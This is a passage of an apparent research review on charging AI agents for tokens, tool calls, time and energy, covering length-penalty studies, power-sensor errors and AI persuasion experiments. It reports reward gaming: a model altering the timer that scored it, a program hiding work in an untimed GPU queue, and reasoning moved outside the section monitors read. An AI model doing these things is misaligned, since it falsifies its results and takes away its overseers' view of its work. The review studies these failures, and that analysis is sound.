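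The two studies also report different starting points for that model. Ling and colleagues measured 720 tokens per GSM8K answer before training, and Peng and colleagues measured 1,683. Differences in prompts and other test settings may explain the gap. An answer of 411 tokens is a saving of 43 percent from the first starting point and 76 percent from the second, even though tokens are supposedly easy to count.

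### What a crude penalty costs

The simplest length penalty subtracts a fixed amount $\gamma$ per token from the reward for a correct answer, so a correct answer of $L$ tokens earns $1 - \gamma L$ and a wrong one earns 0. Peng and colleagues compared it with their own method on DeepScaleR, another model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Training | GSM8K tokens | GSM8K accuracy | AIME 2025 tokens | AIME 2025 accuracy |
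|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,700 | 86.9% | 8,301 | 31.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, no length penalty | 1,424 | 87.2% | 7,994 | 30.8% |
| Fixed price per token | 224 | 77.2% | 6,437 | 27.5% |
| Peng and colleagues' adaptive penalty | 672 | 86.9% | 6,109 | 29.8% |

The fixed penalty made answers to easy problems very short but lowered accuracy on them by nearly ten points. On the competition problems, the adaptive penalty saved more tokens than the fixed one and reduced accuracy less.

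Peng and colleagues give two reasons for the damage. The first is that a single penalty per token can't suit every problem. If $\gamma$ is 0.0001, the penalty on a correct answer of 10,000 tokens cancels its reward, so the model gains nothing by solving a problem that needs that many tokens. The second is that training compares each attempt with the average of its group, which includes wrong answers that carry no length penalty. Suppose two of eight attempts are correct and both take 1,000 tokens. The six wrong ones count as zero tokens, so the average is 250, and each correct answer is treated as 750 tokens too long even though both are the same length. Their method compares correct answers only with other correct answers, and it scales the penalty by the share of attempts that succeed.

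Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, scaled their charge by the same share. They report that DeepSeek-R1 and another reasoning model could write over 10,000 tokens to answer "What is 2 + 3?". After training with the adaptive charge, DeepScaleR used about half as many tokens without a significant loss of accuracy. It also used 5.35 times as many tokens on hard problems as on easy ones, up from 2.41 times before training. A competing model, trained to write exactly the length the user requests, used nearly the same number on both.

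Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, penalized individual reasoning steps instead of the whole answer. They measured how much each step raised the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, and found that only 4 percent of steps raised it by more than 0.5. When an answer was longer than the typical correct one, most of the penalty went to the steps that had contributed least. On five sets of maths problems, the method cut the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's average answer from 9,775 tokens to 3,486 and raised its accuracy from 47.7 to 53.4 percent.

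This is the best trade-off of the three, but it depends on what counts as a useful step. A check that finds nothing wrong probably does little to raise the model's confidence, so much of the penalty would fall on it. Skipping such checks leads to an occasional mistake in a maths problem, but it could mean that the agent in the hall no longer checks whether there really is an emergency.

All three adaptive methods also need the correct answer in advance to tell which attempts succeeded, and Li and colleagues' method uses it to value a step too. An agent that has to clear a hall by Friday has no such answer, so its designer would need another way to decide how much effort the job deserves.

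In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) argue that the length penalty doesn't need to be sophisticated, and blame the accuracy losses in earlier work on poor training methods. They used the simplest penalty, which gives no reward to any answer over a fixed length. At the start of training, nearly half the problems earned no reward on any of 16 attempts, mostly because every attempt ran over the limit, so the model could learn nothing from them. A safeguard in the training algorithm also held back learning on words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often begin a new line of reasoning. After fixing these and other faults, the researchers shortened a 7-billion-parameter model's answers by more than 70 percent and recovered the lost accuracy. With a small set of training problems, however, accuracy still fell on some tasks, and they had to blend the trained model with the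 original to restore it.

A loss of accuracy isn't inevitable, and some of the reported losses reflect the training more than the charge. Whether a given loss is acceptable depends on the measure used. Zhu and Li list one measure of efficiency that squares the accuracy and divides by the number of tokens. By that measure, Ling and colleagues' harshest setting scores 1.7 times as high as their recommended one on MATH-500, although its accuracy is 12 points lower. Peng and colleagues instead subtract five times the relative loss of accuracy from the relative reduction in tokens, which gives the recommended setting a score of 0.48 and the harshest one 0.07.

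### The price the designer sets and the price the model faces

In the formula for an effort penalty, the designer controls how much the agent economizes by choosing the price $\lambda$. A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), partly takes this control away. It scores each attempt by how far its reward lies from the group's average, divided by the spread of rewards in the group:

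$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Suppose every attempt at an easy problem is correct and each token reduces the reward by $\lambda$. The rewards then differ only because of length. Doubling $\lambda$ doubles both the numerator and denominator of each attempt's score, so the scores stay the same. A tiny penalty therefore favors the shortest attempt as strongly as a large one. The size of the penalty matters only when a group contains both right and wrong answers.

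Ling and colleagues ran into this when they tried GRPO. Answers shrank very quickly and training favored short answers over accurate ones, so they switched to a method that doesn't divide by the spread of rewards. Xiang and colleagues did use GRPO, with a coefficient of one ten-millionth. With that coefficient, even a 10,000-token answer loses at most about a thousandth of a point, yet the model's token use fell by half.

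A small penalty on tokens, time or tool calls won't reliably make a model use slightly less of them. The strength of the pressure also depends on the training algorithm and on how often the model already succeeds, and that success rate changes during training.

### Whether the reasoning leaves the counted text

A shorter answer may mean that the model has stopped doing needless work. It may also mean that the model does the work somewhere else. The DeepSeek models put their working between two markers and then write an answer for the user. Before training, all 1,319 of Ling and colleagues' GSM8K answers contained a marked section. Afterwards only 26 did, along with 162 of the 500 answers on MATH-500 and all 30 on AIME. (They don't say which of the two models this was.)

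The paper takes the result as a sign that the model can tell when a question needs no thinking. But in the printed sample answer, the model drops the marked reasoning and still writes a shorter version of it in ordinary text. It adds two people's earnings and subtracts the total from a target, using 54 tokens instead of 265.

Ling and colleagues charged for the whole response, so dropping the markers did not by itself lower the charge, and the fall in tokens is real. If they had charged only for marked text, the charge for nearly every GSM8K answer would have been zero, even though the response still contained the arithmetic. Anyone monitoring the model by reading its marked reasoning would also have had almost nothing to read.

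Li and colleagues' penalty leaves more room for this kind of move. The size of the penalty depends on the excess length, but it applies only to steps before the marker that closes the reasoning section, so a model could learn to put some of its working after that marker. An experimenter would have to compare the length of the text on both sides of the marker to tell whether the model had shortened its working or moved it.

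A model can also shift its working from written text to silent calculation inside the network, as in the *Think Fast* experiments. Ling and colleagues suspect that GSM8K is too easy for their larger model. Their token counts could mean that the model dropped useless text, or that it switched to silent calculation it was always capable of. Either would save money, because each token takes computation, but only the first would be a reduction for someone who wants to limit how much planning an agent does.

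### Tool calls and the unit of count

Charging for actions requires deciding what one action is. Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, trained four models to carry out tasks in simulated services such as banking, email and travel booking. They rewarded a model for covering all the calls in a reference solution, which on its own encourages it to make extra calls in the hope of hitting the right ones. To counter this, they charged for going over a budget:

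$$\text{penalty} = \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{\max(0,\, n - B)}{B}, \qquad B = n^* + \left\lceil \frac{n^*}{2} \right\rceil$$

Here $n$ is the number of calls the model made and $n^*$ is the number in the reference solution. A task that needs four calls has a budget of six, so the model can make two extra calls without a penalty.

They count calls rather than steps because one step can hold several calls. Suppose a task's solution is a single step with three calls. The budget based on calls is five, so a model that makes the right three calls incurs no penalty. If the budget were based on steps, it would be two, and the same perfect solution would incur a penalty of 0.25.

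The hall example shows how much the choice of unit can matter. Suppose finishing the task is again worth 10, and the agent sends its forty polite requests in one of three ways.

| How the agent sends the requests | Steps | Calls | Score at 0.1 per step | Score at 0.1 per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One request per step | 40 | 40 | 6 | 6 |
| Forty calls in one step | 1 | 40 | 9.9 | 6 |
| One script that goes through the list of traders | 1 | 1 | 9.9 | 9.9 |

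The same forty people get the same forty messages each time. With the script, the polite plan scores as well as the false evacuation notice, so bundling helps the harmless plan. It would equally help an agent that sends forty thousand false notices. The script can also contain the message text once instead of forty times, which lowers the token count. Bundling therefore moves cost in the sense of the table at the start, because each counted unit contains more work and whoever runs the script bears that cost.

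*Learning When Not to Act* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares six ways of training a 7-billion-parameter model to use a search engine and a Python interpreter, which runs any program the model writes. On maths problems, where Python is the natural tool, the trained models averaged between 0.96 and 1.32 tool calls per problem. They averaged between 2 and 4.5 on questions that require facts from several documents.

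The number of tool calls per maths problem hardly changes with difficulty. The model trained with Chen and colleagues' own method made 1.01 calls per problem on GSM8K, where it got 92 percent right, and 1.00 on AIME 2024, where it got 30 percent. A script counts as one call whether it does a single addition or an entire search through cases. Chen and colleagues didn't count the operations inside each script, so it is unknown how much the work per call varied.

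The method has the model make at least two of every 16 attempts without tools, to test whether it needs them. It then reduces the reward for extra calls, mainly on problems that the model usually gets right. A correct attempt with two more calls than the fewest used in any correct attempt keeps about 24 percent of its reward if the model succeeds in 14 of the 16 attempts, but 89 percent if the model succeeds in only two.

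Compared with ordinary GRPO, the method reduced calls by 18 to 25 percent in three models and raised their scores. Removing the penalty increased the number of calls from 1.99 to 3.49 on HotpotQA, whose questions require several documents. On maths, the number rose only from 1.03 to 1.06, because one call could already hold everything needed and there was little left to save.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether the model made up for fewer calls by writing more, and found that it used fewer tokens than models trained with GRPO or another standard method. This is one of the better-supported examples of real savings, because calls and tokens both fell while the results improved. Neither count includes the computation done by the search engine or the Python programs.

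### When models ignore a budget or avoid their tools

A designer who can't retrain a model might tell it what tool calls cost. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried this with web search in *To Call or Not to Call*. Their prompts give the model 500 questions to answer, 10,000 dollars to spend and a price per call. At 100 dollars a call, for instance, it can afford to search for one question in five. The prompts also include how many questions the model has answered and how many calls it has made, and one version adds how many calls remain.

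Models often exceeded explicit budgets, and they lost track of how much remained when they had to calculate it themselves. Charging them for usage had inconsistent effects and sometimes increased it. A prompt can't enforce a budget, so the program that runs the agent has to refuse calls once the budget is spent.

Enforcing the cap limits how many calls a model makes but does not improve its choice of which calls to make. In a test that involved describing people, products and other entities, GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available OpenAI model, had no budget and searched for 30 percent of the items, scoring 0.72 out of 1. It would have scored 0.76 by searching every time and 0.81 by searching only when that helped, which was on 61 percent of items. Searching worsened the descriptions of 48 of the 150 items that the model already described well unaided. The model could therefore have skipped some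 searches without lowering its score, but most of the searches it did skip would have helped.

Wu and colleagues trained a small classifier to read a model's internal state and predict whether it needed help. On average, models used a limited budget better with the classifier, but there were exceptions. With searches allowed on 40 percent of items, the classifier raised one Qwen model's score from 0.74 to 0.78, but with 20 percent allowed, it lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score from 0.68 to 0.66.

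Budgets can also be too tight. Abdelaziz and colleagues retrained their smallest model without the allowance for extra calls, so that any call beyond the reference number was penalized. Its score on one test of multi-step tool use fell from 29.0 to 22.4, below the 25.0 it reached with no penalty for calls. The comparison deserves some caution, because generating the training data with a different model moved the same score by 6.4 points, and they describe the results of that change as within noise.

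Chen and colleagues warn of a more complete failure, in which a strong penalty early in training teaches a model to avoid tools altogether instead of learning when they help. They argue for this, but their tests show only that a moderate penalty improved results and that a very large one could reduce accuracy. The warning is plausible, since Cohen and colleagues' agent never learned anything useful under a high penalty per token. The call count wouldn't reveal the problem, because zero calls is a perfect score. In Wu and colleagues' entity test, one Mistral model never searched, even without a penalty. It scored 0.70 and would have scored 0.83 if it had searched every time.

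### Time, and timers within reach

Researchers usually shorten models' answers so that users wait less, but most studies count tokens instead of reporting latency. Zhu and Li explain that this is because latency depends heavily on the hardware, the software that runs the model and the model's size.

Liu and colleagues did measure elapsed time. Because their trained model writes short answers, it can write several at once. On AIME 2024 it reached 27 percent higher accuracy than the original model in the same thinking time. Each answer uses fewer tokens, but running several in parallel reduces or eliminates the saving. If each answer is 70 percent shorter, three use 90 percent as many tokens as one original answer, and four use 120 percent. Neither a charge for time nor a token limit on each answer would reflect the increase in total tokens.

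A model rewarded for the speed of a program it writes may be able to change the measured time directly. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that a model had altered the timer used to score it. This falsifies the measurement, since the program can appear faster without running any faster.

The CUDA-L1 study (July 2025), which trained a model to write faster programs for graphics processors, reported a subtler case. A graphics processor can work through several queues of instructions at once, but the test timed only the main one. A program could put its work in another queue and appear to finish early. This resembles displaced work, but it belongs with the falsified measurements because the same processor still did the work and the user still had to wait for it.

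In length training, a separate program counts the model's tokens, so the model can lower the count only by writing less. But an agent that can run code on the machine that times it can either work faster or tamper with the timer, and a reward based on measured speed is the same either way.

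## Measurements of energy and of the changing cost of the same work

Energy looks like the hardest of the four measures to fake. An agent may be able to tamper with a timer, but it can't compute, send a message or move a robot arm without using energy. Energy also has a standard unit, and an operator can put the meter on the power cable, out of the agent's reach. Some of the energy used in computing even has a physical minimum.

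### The physical floor

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, proposed that erasing a bit of information always releases some heat. Erasing means resetting a memory cell to a fixed value, whatever it held before. The minimum depends only on the temperature $T$:

$$E_{\min} = k_B T \ln 2$$

where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, about $1.38 \times 10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin. At room temperature (300 kelvin) this is about $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules, so one joule is enough to erase at most $3.5 \times 10^{20}$ bits.

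Current chips use far more energy than the Landauer limit. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) puts current AI accelerators at 10 to 100 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, which is 3.5 to 35 billion times the limit for one bit. Each operation involves many bits, so a comparison per switch is fairer. According to *Photons = Tokens* (2026), a modern logic gate uses roughly a thousand to a million times the limit each time it switches.

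Some of that gap will remain, because a switch that operated at the limit would make too many errors. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, added up the least energy that conventional chips need for switching, wiring and leakage, and estimated a maximum of $4.7 \times 10^{15}$ four-bit operations per joule, about 200 times better than the chips of the time. The estimate is rough, since their range for switching alone spans a factor of more than 3,000. The estimate also leaves out reversible chips, which would recover most of their energy instead of releasing it as heat.

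Landauer's principle limits how many choices an agent can record with a joule, but not how large the consequences of those choices can be. If each of the million houses blacked out by the button draws one kilowatt, an hour's blackout withholds 3.6 trillion joules. A 150-token command uses about 33 joules at the rate assumed for the evacuation notice, so each joule the agent spends withholds about 100 billion joules from the houses. The power grid supplies that energy, and the command only determines whether it reaches the houses.

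Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, propose measuring efficiency as empowerment per joule, which is an agent's empowerment divided by its expected energy use. They warn that values are comparable only within a fixed benchmark. As a safety measure, empowerment per joule would have the same flaw as empowerment, which assigns one bit to the blackout button.

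### Charging for usable order

In forum discussions of satisficing agents, one participant suggested penalizing an agent for using negentropy instead of energy or computing time, and argued that this would actually bound the agent. Negentropy is, loosely, a system's remaining distance from complete disorder. A chip turns the energy it draws into an equal amount of heat, which can do much less work. Charged batteries, fuel and blank memory all contain negentropy, and the supply is finite.

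The suggestion does fix one flaw in an energy budget. The minimum energy for erasing a bit falls with temperature, so in surroundings at 3 kelvin a joule could erase 100 times as many bits as at room temperature. In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson used a similar idea to argue that a civilization in an ever-colder universe could think forever on a finite store of energy. A negentropy charge would remove this discount. When a machine releases heat $Q$ at temperature $T$, it adds entropy of

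$$\Delta S = \frac{Q}{T}$$

to its surroundings. For one erased bit, the minimum is $k_B \ln 2$ at any temperature.

For an agent in an ordinary data centre, however, a charge for entropy would work almost the same way as a charge for energy. Nearly all the electricity turns into heat at roughly room temperature, so the entropy produced is the energy divided by about 300 kelvin. The agent would rank its plans in the same order under either charge, and would still prefer the false evacuation notice to the forty requests.

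The two charges differ for machines close to the physical limits, where negentropy is hard to measure. Takahashi and Hayashi describe a machine that receives $n$ bits of blank memory from outside. It copies $n$ bits of information into that memory by flipping each blank bit whose counterpart is a 1. Repeating the operation restores the blank memory, so the copying erases nothing, and a slow enough machine could do it with almost no heat. A heat meter would read close to zero although the machine had gained $n$ bits. Whoever blanked the memory did the work, so this is displaced work on a microscopic scale. Takahashi and Hayashi therefore require the accounts to include any memory prepared elsewhere.

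Even a complete account of energy use would not, in principle, limit how much an agent thinks. An ideal reversible computer could run any number of steps on arbitrarily little energy if it ran slowly enough and erased nothing. A penalty on energy use would limit its speed and its supply of fresh memory, but not the number of steps.

Participants in the forum discussions also asked whose negentropy should count, and ran into the same difficulty as with a charge for delegated thinking.

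*Entropy production partially solves the Strawberry Problem* proposes a more practical version, which limits how far the rate of entropy production in the local region may depart from what it would be if the AI did nothing. The Strawberry Problem, which comes from Yudkowsky, is to get an AI to make two strawberries that are identical down to their cells without doing anything disruptive. The proposal relies on the conjecture that useful tasks require producing far less entropy than an existential disaster does.

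The conjecture is plausible for disasters that require a lot of physical work, such as turning galaxies into pink-painted cars. It is much less plausible for the hall. Suppose that 300 people would take ten minutes to leave the building, while the forty traders would each spend an hour carrying tables. If everyone gives off an extra 200 watts of heat while moving, the evacuation produces 36 megajoules and carrying the tables produces 29. An energy limit would have to fall between those two figures to allow the tables to be carried but forbid the evacuation.

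The same proposal would use an agent's entropy production to cap the number of steps in its search, whatever technology the agent runs on. By the proposal's own account, this cap is many orders of magnitude above what today's computers can do. A machine that gives off 1,000 watts of heat at room temperature could, at the physical limit, erase $3.5 \times 10^{23}$ bits per second.

### What a power sensor misses

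A designer who penalizes an AI system for using electricity has to measure that use, and the most convenient instrument is the sensor built into the graphics card. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested the sensors on more than 70 NVIDIA graphics cards by running a program that switched each card between high and low power in a regular pattern. For the cards in their own laboratory, they also compared the sensor readings with those of an external meter between the power supply and the card.

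Yang and colleagues found errors of about 5 percent in the power readings from NVIDIA cards, or 35 watts on a card that draws 700, compared with the maximum of 5 watts stated in NVIDIA's documentation. The error was proportional to the true power on each card, so the readings work well for comparing two programs on the same card. They are less reliable for comparing different cards, because one may read high and another low.

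Timing caused larger errors. On the A100 and H100, two data-centre GPUs, the sensor averages the power over 25 milliseconds and then does not measure the next 75. One program, run several times on an A100, appeared to draw from 80 to 200 watts. When the test pattern repeated every 100 milliseconds, the measurement errors had a standard deviation of up to 30 percent. Adding short pauses, so that the sensor caught different parts of the pattern, reduced the standard deviation to below 5 percent.

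An agent might try to do its heavy computing in the 75 milliseconds that the sensor ignores. This would be difficult, because Yang and colleagues found no way for a user to synchronize a program with the sensor. A long run would also average out much of the error.

Some graphics cards have a counter that adds up energy continuously. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) uses it because power readings averaged over a second can't resolve short bursts of work. But *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) notes that many workstation and consumer cards lack the counter. Its software records the source of every energy figure and rejects readings of zero, since a counter that silently failed would make the result look excellent. An effort penalty based on energy would have the same weakness, because an agent whose meter failed would appear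 to have used no effort.

Energy measurements also have to separate the agent's use from that of everything else on the machine. *The Energy Blind Spot* (2026) checked seven possible sources of energy readings on a small NVIDIA-based computer, the ASUS Ascent GX10. Only one worked, and it covered only the graphics processor. An operator running an agent alongside other programs on that computer would have no standard way to work out the agent's share of the energy.

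### Which machines to count

These instrument errors affect the result much less than the choice of what to include. The figure of 0.24 watt-hours for a median Gemini prompt covers most of the equipment Google uses to answer it. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* also gives a narrower count, closer to those in earlier studies.

| Energy per median prompt, May 2025 | Wide count (Wh) | Narrow count (Wh) |
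|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Host processors and memory | 0.06 | not counted |
| Idle machines kept ready | 0.02 | not counted |
| Cooling and other overhead | 0.02 | not counted |
| Total | 0.24 | 0.10 |

The wide count is 2.4 times the narrow one. The figures for the chips differ because the narrow count uses only the most efficient tenth of data centres, where the chips are busier. Two earlier measurement methods gave results that differed sixfold for Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model.

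Even the wide count leaves out training, the user's own device and the network outside the data centre. It also describes a typical prompt, because Google ranked its models by average energy per prompt and took the average for the model that served the median prompt. A few prompts with very high token counts use a disproportionate amount of energy, and Google chose the median so that they would not skew the figure. Long agent runs probably resemble those prompts more than the typical one.

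Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) measured an agent's energy use directly in *Where Does the Energy Go?* They ran Qwen3.8-27B, an openly available model with 27 billion parameters, on a server with two graphics cards and gave it 50 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. One task used about 2,989 kilojoules, roughly 3,500 times as much as Google's median prompt, even without counting the energy used to cool the building.

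The graphics cards used 56 percent of that energy and the main processors used 24 percent. Most of the rest went to fans, power conversion and other parts. While the agent waited for a command or a software test to finish, the two cards' combined power use dropped from about 800 watts to 150, but the main processors kept working. A charge based on the graphics cards alone would miss 44 percent of the energy and much of the work done by the agent's tools.

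### What changes the energy without changing the work

On one server, with one way of running the model, Luo and colleagues compared energy use on competition maths problems with the model's extended thinking switched on and off. With thinking on, the model wrote 75 percent more tokens and used 76 percent more energy. Energy per token hardly changed, so in that setting a charge on energy would add little beyond a charge on tokens.

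The energy per token depended heavily on how the server was used. A server can generate text for many users at once, and the extra users add little to its power draw. Each token used 2.96 joules at one request per second and 0.92 joules at sixteen. The programming agent, working alone, used 58.4 joules per output token, 63 times as much as at the busiest setting. Part of that difference reflects real work, since the agent had to reread a growing history and wait for its tools. The rest comes from the agent having the server to itself.

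An agent with a fixed energy budget could therefore write about three times as much text at a busy hour as at a quiet one, without changing its own behaviour. An operator could correct for this by counting a standard number of joules per token, but the energy budget would then be a token budget. Luo and colleagues studied one server and one model, so other machines may give quite different ratios.

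### Why a fixed cap loosens over time

Energy use also changes from year to year. Google reports that the energy for its median text prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. It attributes a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to keeping machines busier. Both the prompts and the model serving the median prompt could have changed during the year, so the energy needed for a given task did not necessarily fall 33-fold. Hardware alone improves much more slowly. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of about 2.7 years for the energy efficiency of graphics chips, or about 1.3-fold a year.

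If the cost of the same work falls by a factor $g$ each year, a constant cap permits

$$W(t) = W_0 \, g^{\,t}$$

where $W_0$ is the amount of work the cap permits at the start and $t$ is the number of years. The table is illustrative. Its middle row assumes that the same work needs a third as much each year, and the other two rows show how widely the answer varies with the rate.

| Yearly fall in the cost of the same work | Work permitted after one year | After two years |
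|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (the trend in chip efficiency) | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 3-fold (assumed) | 3 times | 9 times |
| 33-fold (the fall for Gemini's median prompt) | 33 times | about 1,100 times |

The figure in the last row is almost certainly too high for a fixed task, and one year's fall predicts the next year's poorly. The figure in the first row is too low because it leaves out every improvement in models and software.

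A cap in joules loosens faster than a cap on operations. If better software cuts the operations needed for a task to a third each year, a cap on operations permits nine times the work after two years. If chips also become 1.3 times as energy-efficient each year, a cap in joules permits about fifteen times the work. Ho and colleagues estimated that conventional chips could still improve 200-fold, which would take about 20 years at the past rate.

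When extra effort brings diminishing returns, a drop in the measured effort for the same work weakens a per-unit penalty less than it weakens a cap. In the earlier pink-car example, each unit of effort cut the chance of failure tenfold, and a penalty of 0.001 per unit stopped the agent after three units. If the work in each of those units now measures only a ninth as much, the penalty for it falls to about 0.00011. The agent then does a fourth unit's worth of work, which adds 0.0009 to its chance of success, but not a fifth, which would add only 0.00009. A cap that originally allowed three units' worth of work would now allow 27. The penalty protects less well when returns don't diminish, for instance if the agent gains equally from every additional person it contacts.

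Tightening the cap every year by the fall in the cost of a reference task would hold the permitted amount of work steady only for tasks whose costs fall at the same rate. If a programming task becomes nine times cheaper and a legal one only twice as cheap, a cap adjusted for programming leaves the agent with two ninths of the legal work it could do before, while a cap adjusted for legal work lets it do four and a half times as much programming. The method also can't be applied to tasks that no earlier model could do, because they have no old cost to compare with.

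## Experiments that record both effort and effect

Even a cap that someone tightens every year is useful only if an agent's effects shrink along with the measure. Checking this requires experiments that record both what a model used and what changed as a result. Researchers have run such experiments on political persuasion, measuring changes in people's opinions or behaviour; on simulated cyberattacks, measuring progress through the attack; and on a grid game, measuring damage to the surroundings.

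### Model size and persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models*, had 24 models write 720 short messages on ten US policy issues. They ran a survey experiment with 25,982 people and compared the opinions of those who read a message with those of a control group who read none. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points. The effect $E$ grew with the logarithm of the model's parameter count $N$:

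$$E(N) = a + 1.26 \ln N$$

A model ten times as large was about 2.9 points more persuasive, but this gain was hard to detect among the largest models. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, leading commercial models at the time, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters.

Longer messages were not reliably more persuasive, but nearly all the messages had roughly 150 to 250 words, so the experiment could reveal little about length. The only feature that predicted persuasiveness was whether the model had written coherent text on the right subject and for the right side. After adjusting for this, Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant effect of model size. They had not planned that analysis in advance, but it suggests that larger models were more persuasive mainly because they avoided failures that the best small models also avoided.

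Larger gains were possible in conversations. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue for positions on 707 issues with 76,977 people in the UK. The conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes.

| Change | Extra effort | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold training compute | depends on how the developer spends it | 1.59 |
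| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | none when the model runs | 3.50 |
| Choosing the best of at least 12 replies (open models) | writing and scoring the other replies | 2.32 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | a few words of instruction, plus any longer replies | 2.29 |
| Giving the model details about the person | some extra text to read | 0.43 |
| A conversation instead of one 200-word message | about seven exchanges | 2.94 to 3.60 |

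Post-training is the training a developer does after a model has learned to predict text. On the fitted line, matching the gain from GPT-4o's newer post-training would take about 160 times the training compute. A charge per token or per operation would not distinguish the two versions of GPT-4o.

Training compute is also a poor guide to how much compute a model needs to run. Llama 3 8B took more than twice as much compute to train as Qwen1.5 14B because its developer trained it on more text, but it needs fewer operations per token because it is smaller. A penalty on the compute used to run a model would favour the one that took more compute to train.

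Choosing the best of several replies raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, level with one version of GPT-4o. This took more effort than the model's size suggests, because the model wrote at least 12 replies for each one the person saw. A version of GPT-4o, which took roughly 50 times as much compute to train as the Llama model, scored the replies. A count of messages sent would miss the unused replies, and a measure that covered only the Llama model would also miss the scoring work displaced to GPT-4o.

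Seven exchanges moved opinion about one and a half times as far as a single message, so each message in a conversation had, on average, roughly a fifth of the effect of a message sent alone. An agent penalized for each message would have good reason to send only one.

None of these measures of effort shows whether the claims are true. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the share of its claims that a fact-checking model rated as accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. They also used the model, prompt and training to predict which conversations would be most persuasive. In the top 500, the average effect was 15.9 points, and nearly 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate.

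### Shorter messages with a smaller effect

The closest thing to an effort cap in this research is one condition in a later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Across 18,978 conversations, leading models were more persuasive than several groups of people, including championship debaters. The researchers then made some of the models write messages as short as the debaters' and wait about as long before replying.

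| | AI without limits | AI with limits | Debaters after coaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 294 | 55 | 59 |
| Seconds before a reply | under 1 | 92 | 110 |
| Exchanges per conversation | 6.5 | 6.4 | 4.7 |
| Checkable claims per conversation | about 37 | about 12 | about 5 |
| Shift in opinion, in points | about 13.8 | about 9.7 | 9.7 |

The limits cut the text per conversation by about four fifths, from roughly 1,900 words to 350, but cut the persuasive effect by only about 30 percent. The number of messages barely changed, so an action count would have shown almost no difference between the two versions. The researchers shortened and slowed the messages at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the lost persuasion came from each change.

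Suppose an agent could choose only between the two styles and its task value were the shift in opinion. A penalty above about 0.0027 points per word would make it choose the short messages, and it would keep 70 percent of its effect.

With limits, the models made a checkable claim about every 29 words, compared with about every 52 words without them. This resembles the bundled tool calls described earlier.

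Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of claims explains most of the AI's advantage. Across 13 groups of conversations, the logarithm of the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims accounted for less, 75 percent. But the coached debaters were as persuasive as the limited AI while making fewer than half as many claims, so people can persuade in some way that the count doesn't measure. The count would also be easy to game as a measure of effort, since a writer can merge two claims into one or imply something without stating it.

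Some models regularly wrote more than the target length given in the prompt and others wrote less, so the researchers recalculated the target every day. For example, if the goal was an average of 51 words and a model had averaged 60 over the first 40 percent of its conversations, they would ask for 45 from then on. This kept the average length close to the goal, but individual messages could still exceed it.

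### Opinions, actions and the passage of time

Changing someone's opinion on a survey scale is only one kind of influence. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 people in the UK to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points compared with a conversation on a neutral subject.

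The persuasion methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was 0.05. Of eight strategies, telling the model to give information about the issue was among the best for changing opinions but the worst for collecting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. Letting the model combine all the strategies raised signing by 23.7 points.

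With only 15 combinations, a true correlation between about −0.5 and 0.5 could easily produce an observed correlation of 0.05. The eight strategies also differed little in how many signatures they won, which makes any relationship hard to detect. The result is still a problem for anyone who wants to use claims or words as a stand-in for influence. People's own reports of how much they had learned correlated closely (0.87) with the change in their opinions, but not at all with their signatures.

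The size of an effect also depends on when someone measures it, and a conversation's token count doesn't show how long its effect lasts. In September 2026, five to ten months after the debater study's conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues asked the participants again. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the same study, an AI raising money for Save the Children increased donations by 21.3 pence for every pound that participants could give, compared with 6.6 pence for professional fundraisers. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation, though the charity presumably kept the original money.

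### Token budgets in simulated cyberattacks

Cyber evaluations test compute caps more fairly because they vary the token budget directly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs models through cyber ranges, simulated networks with no active defenders. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. Another, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system.

Within a single model, more tokens bring more progress. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the success rate on a set of separate cyber tasks rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens allowed:

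$$S(B) \approx a + b \log_2 B$$

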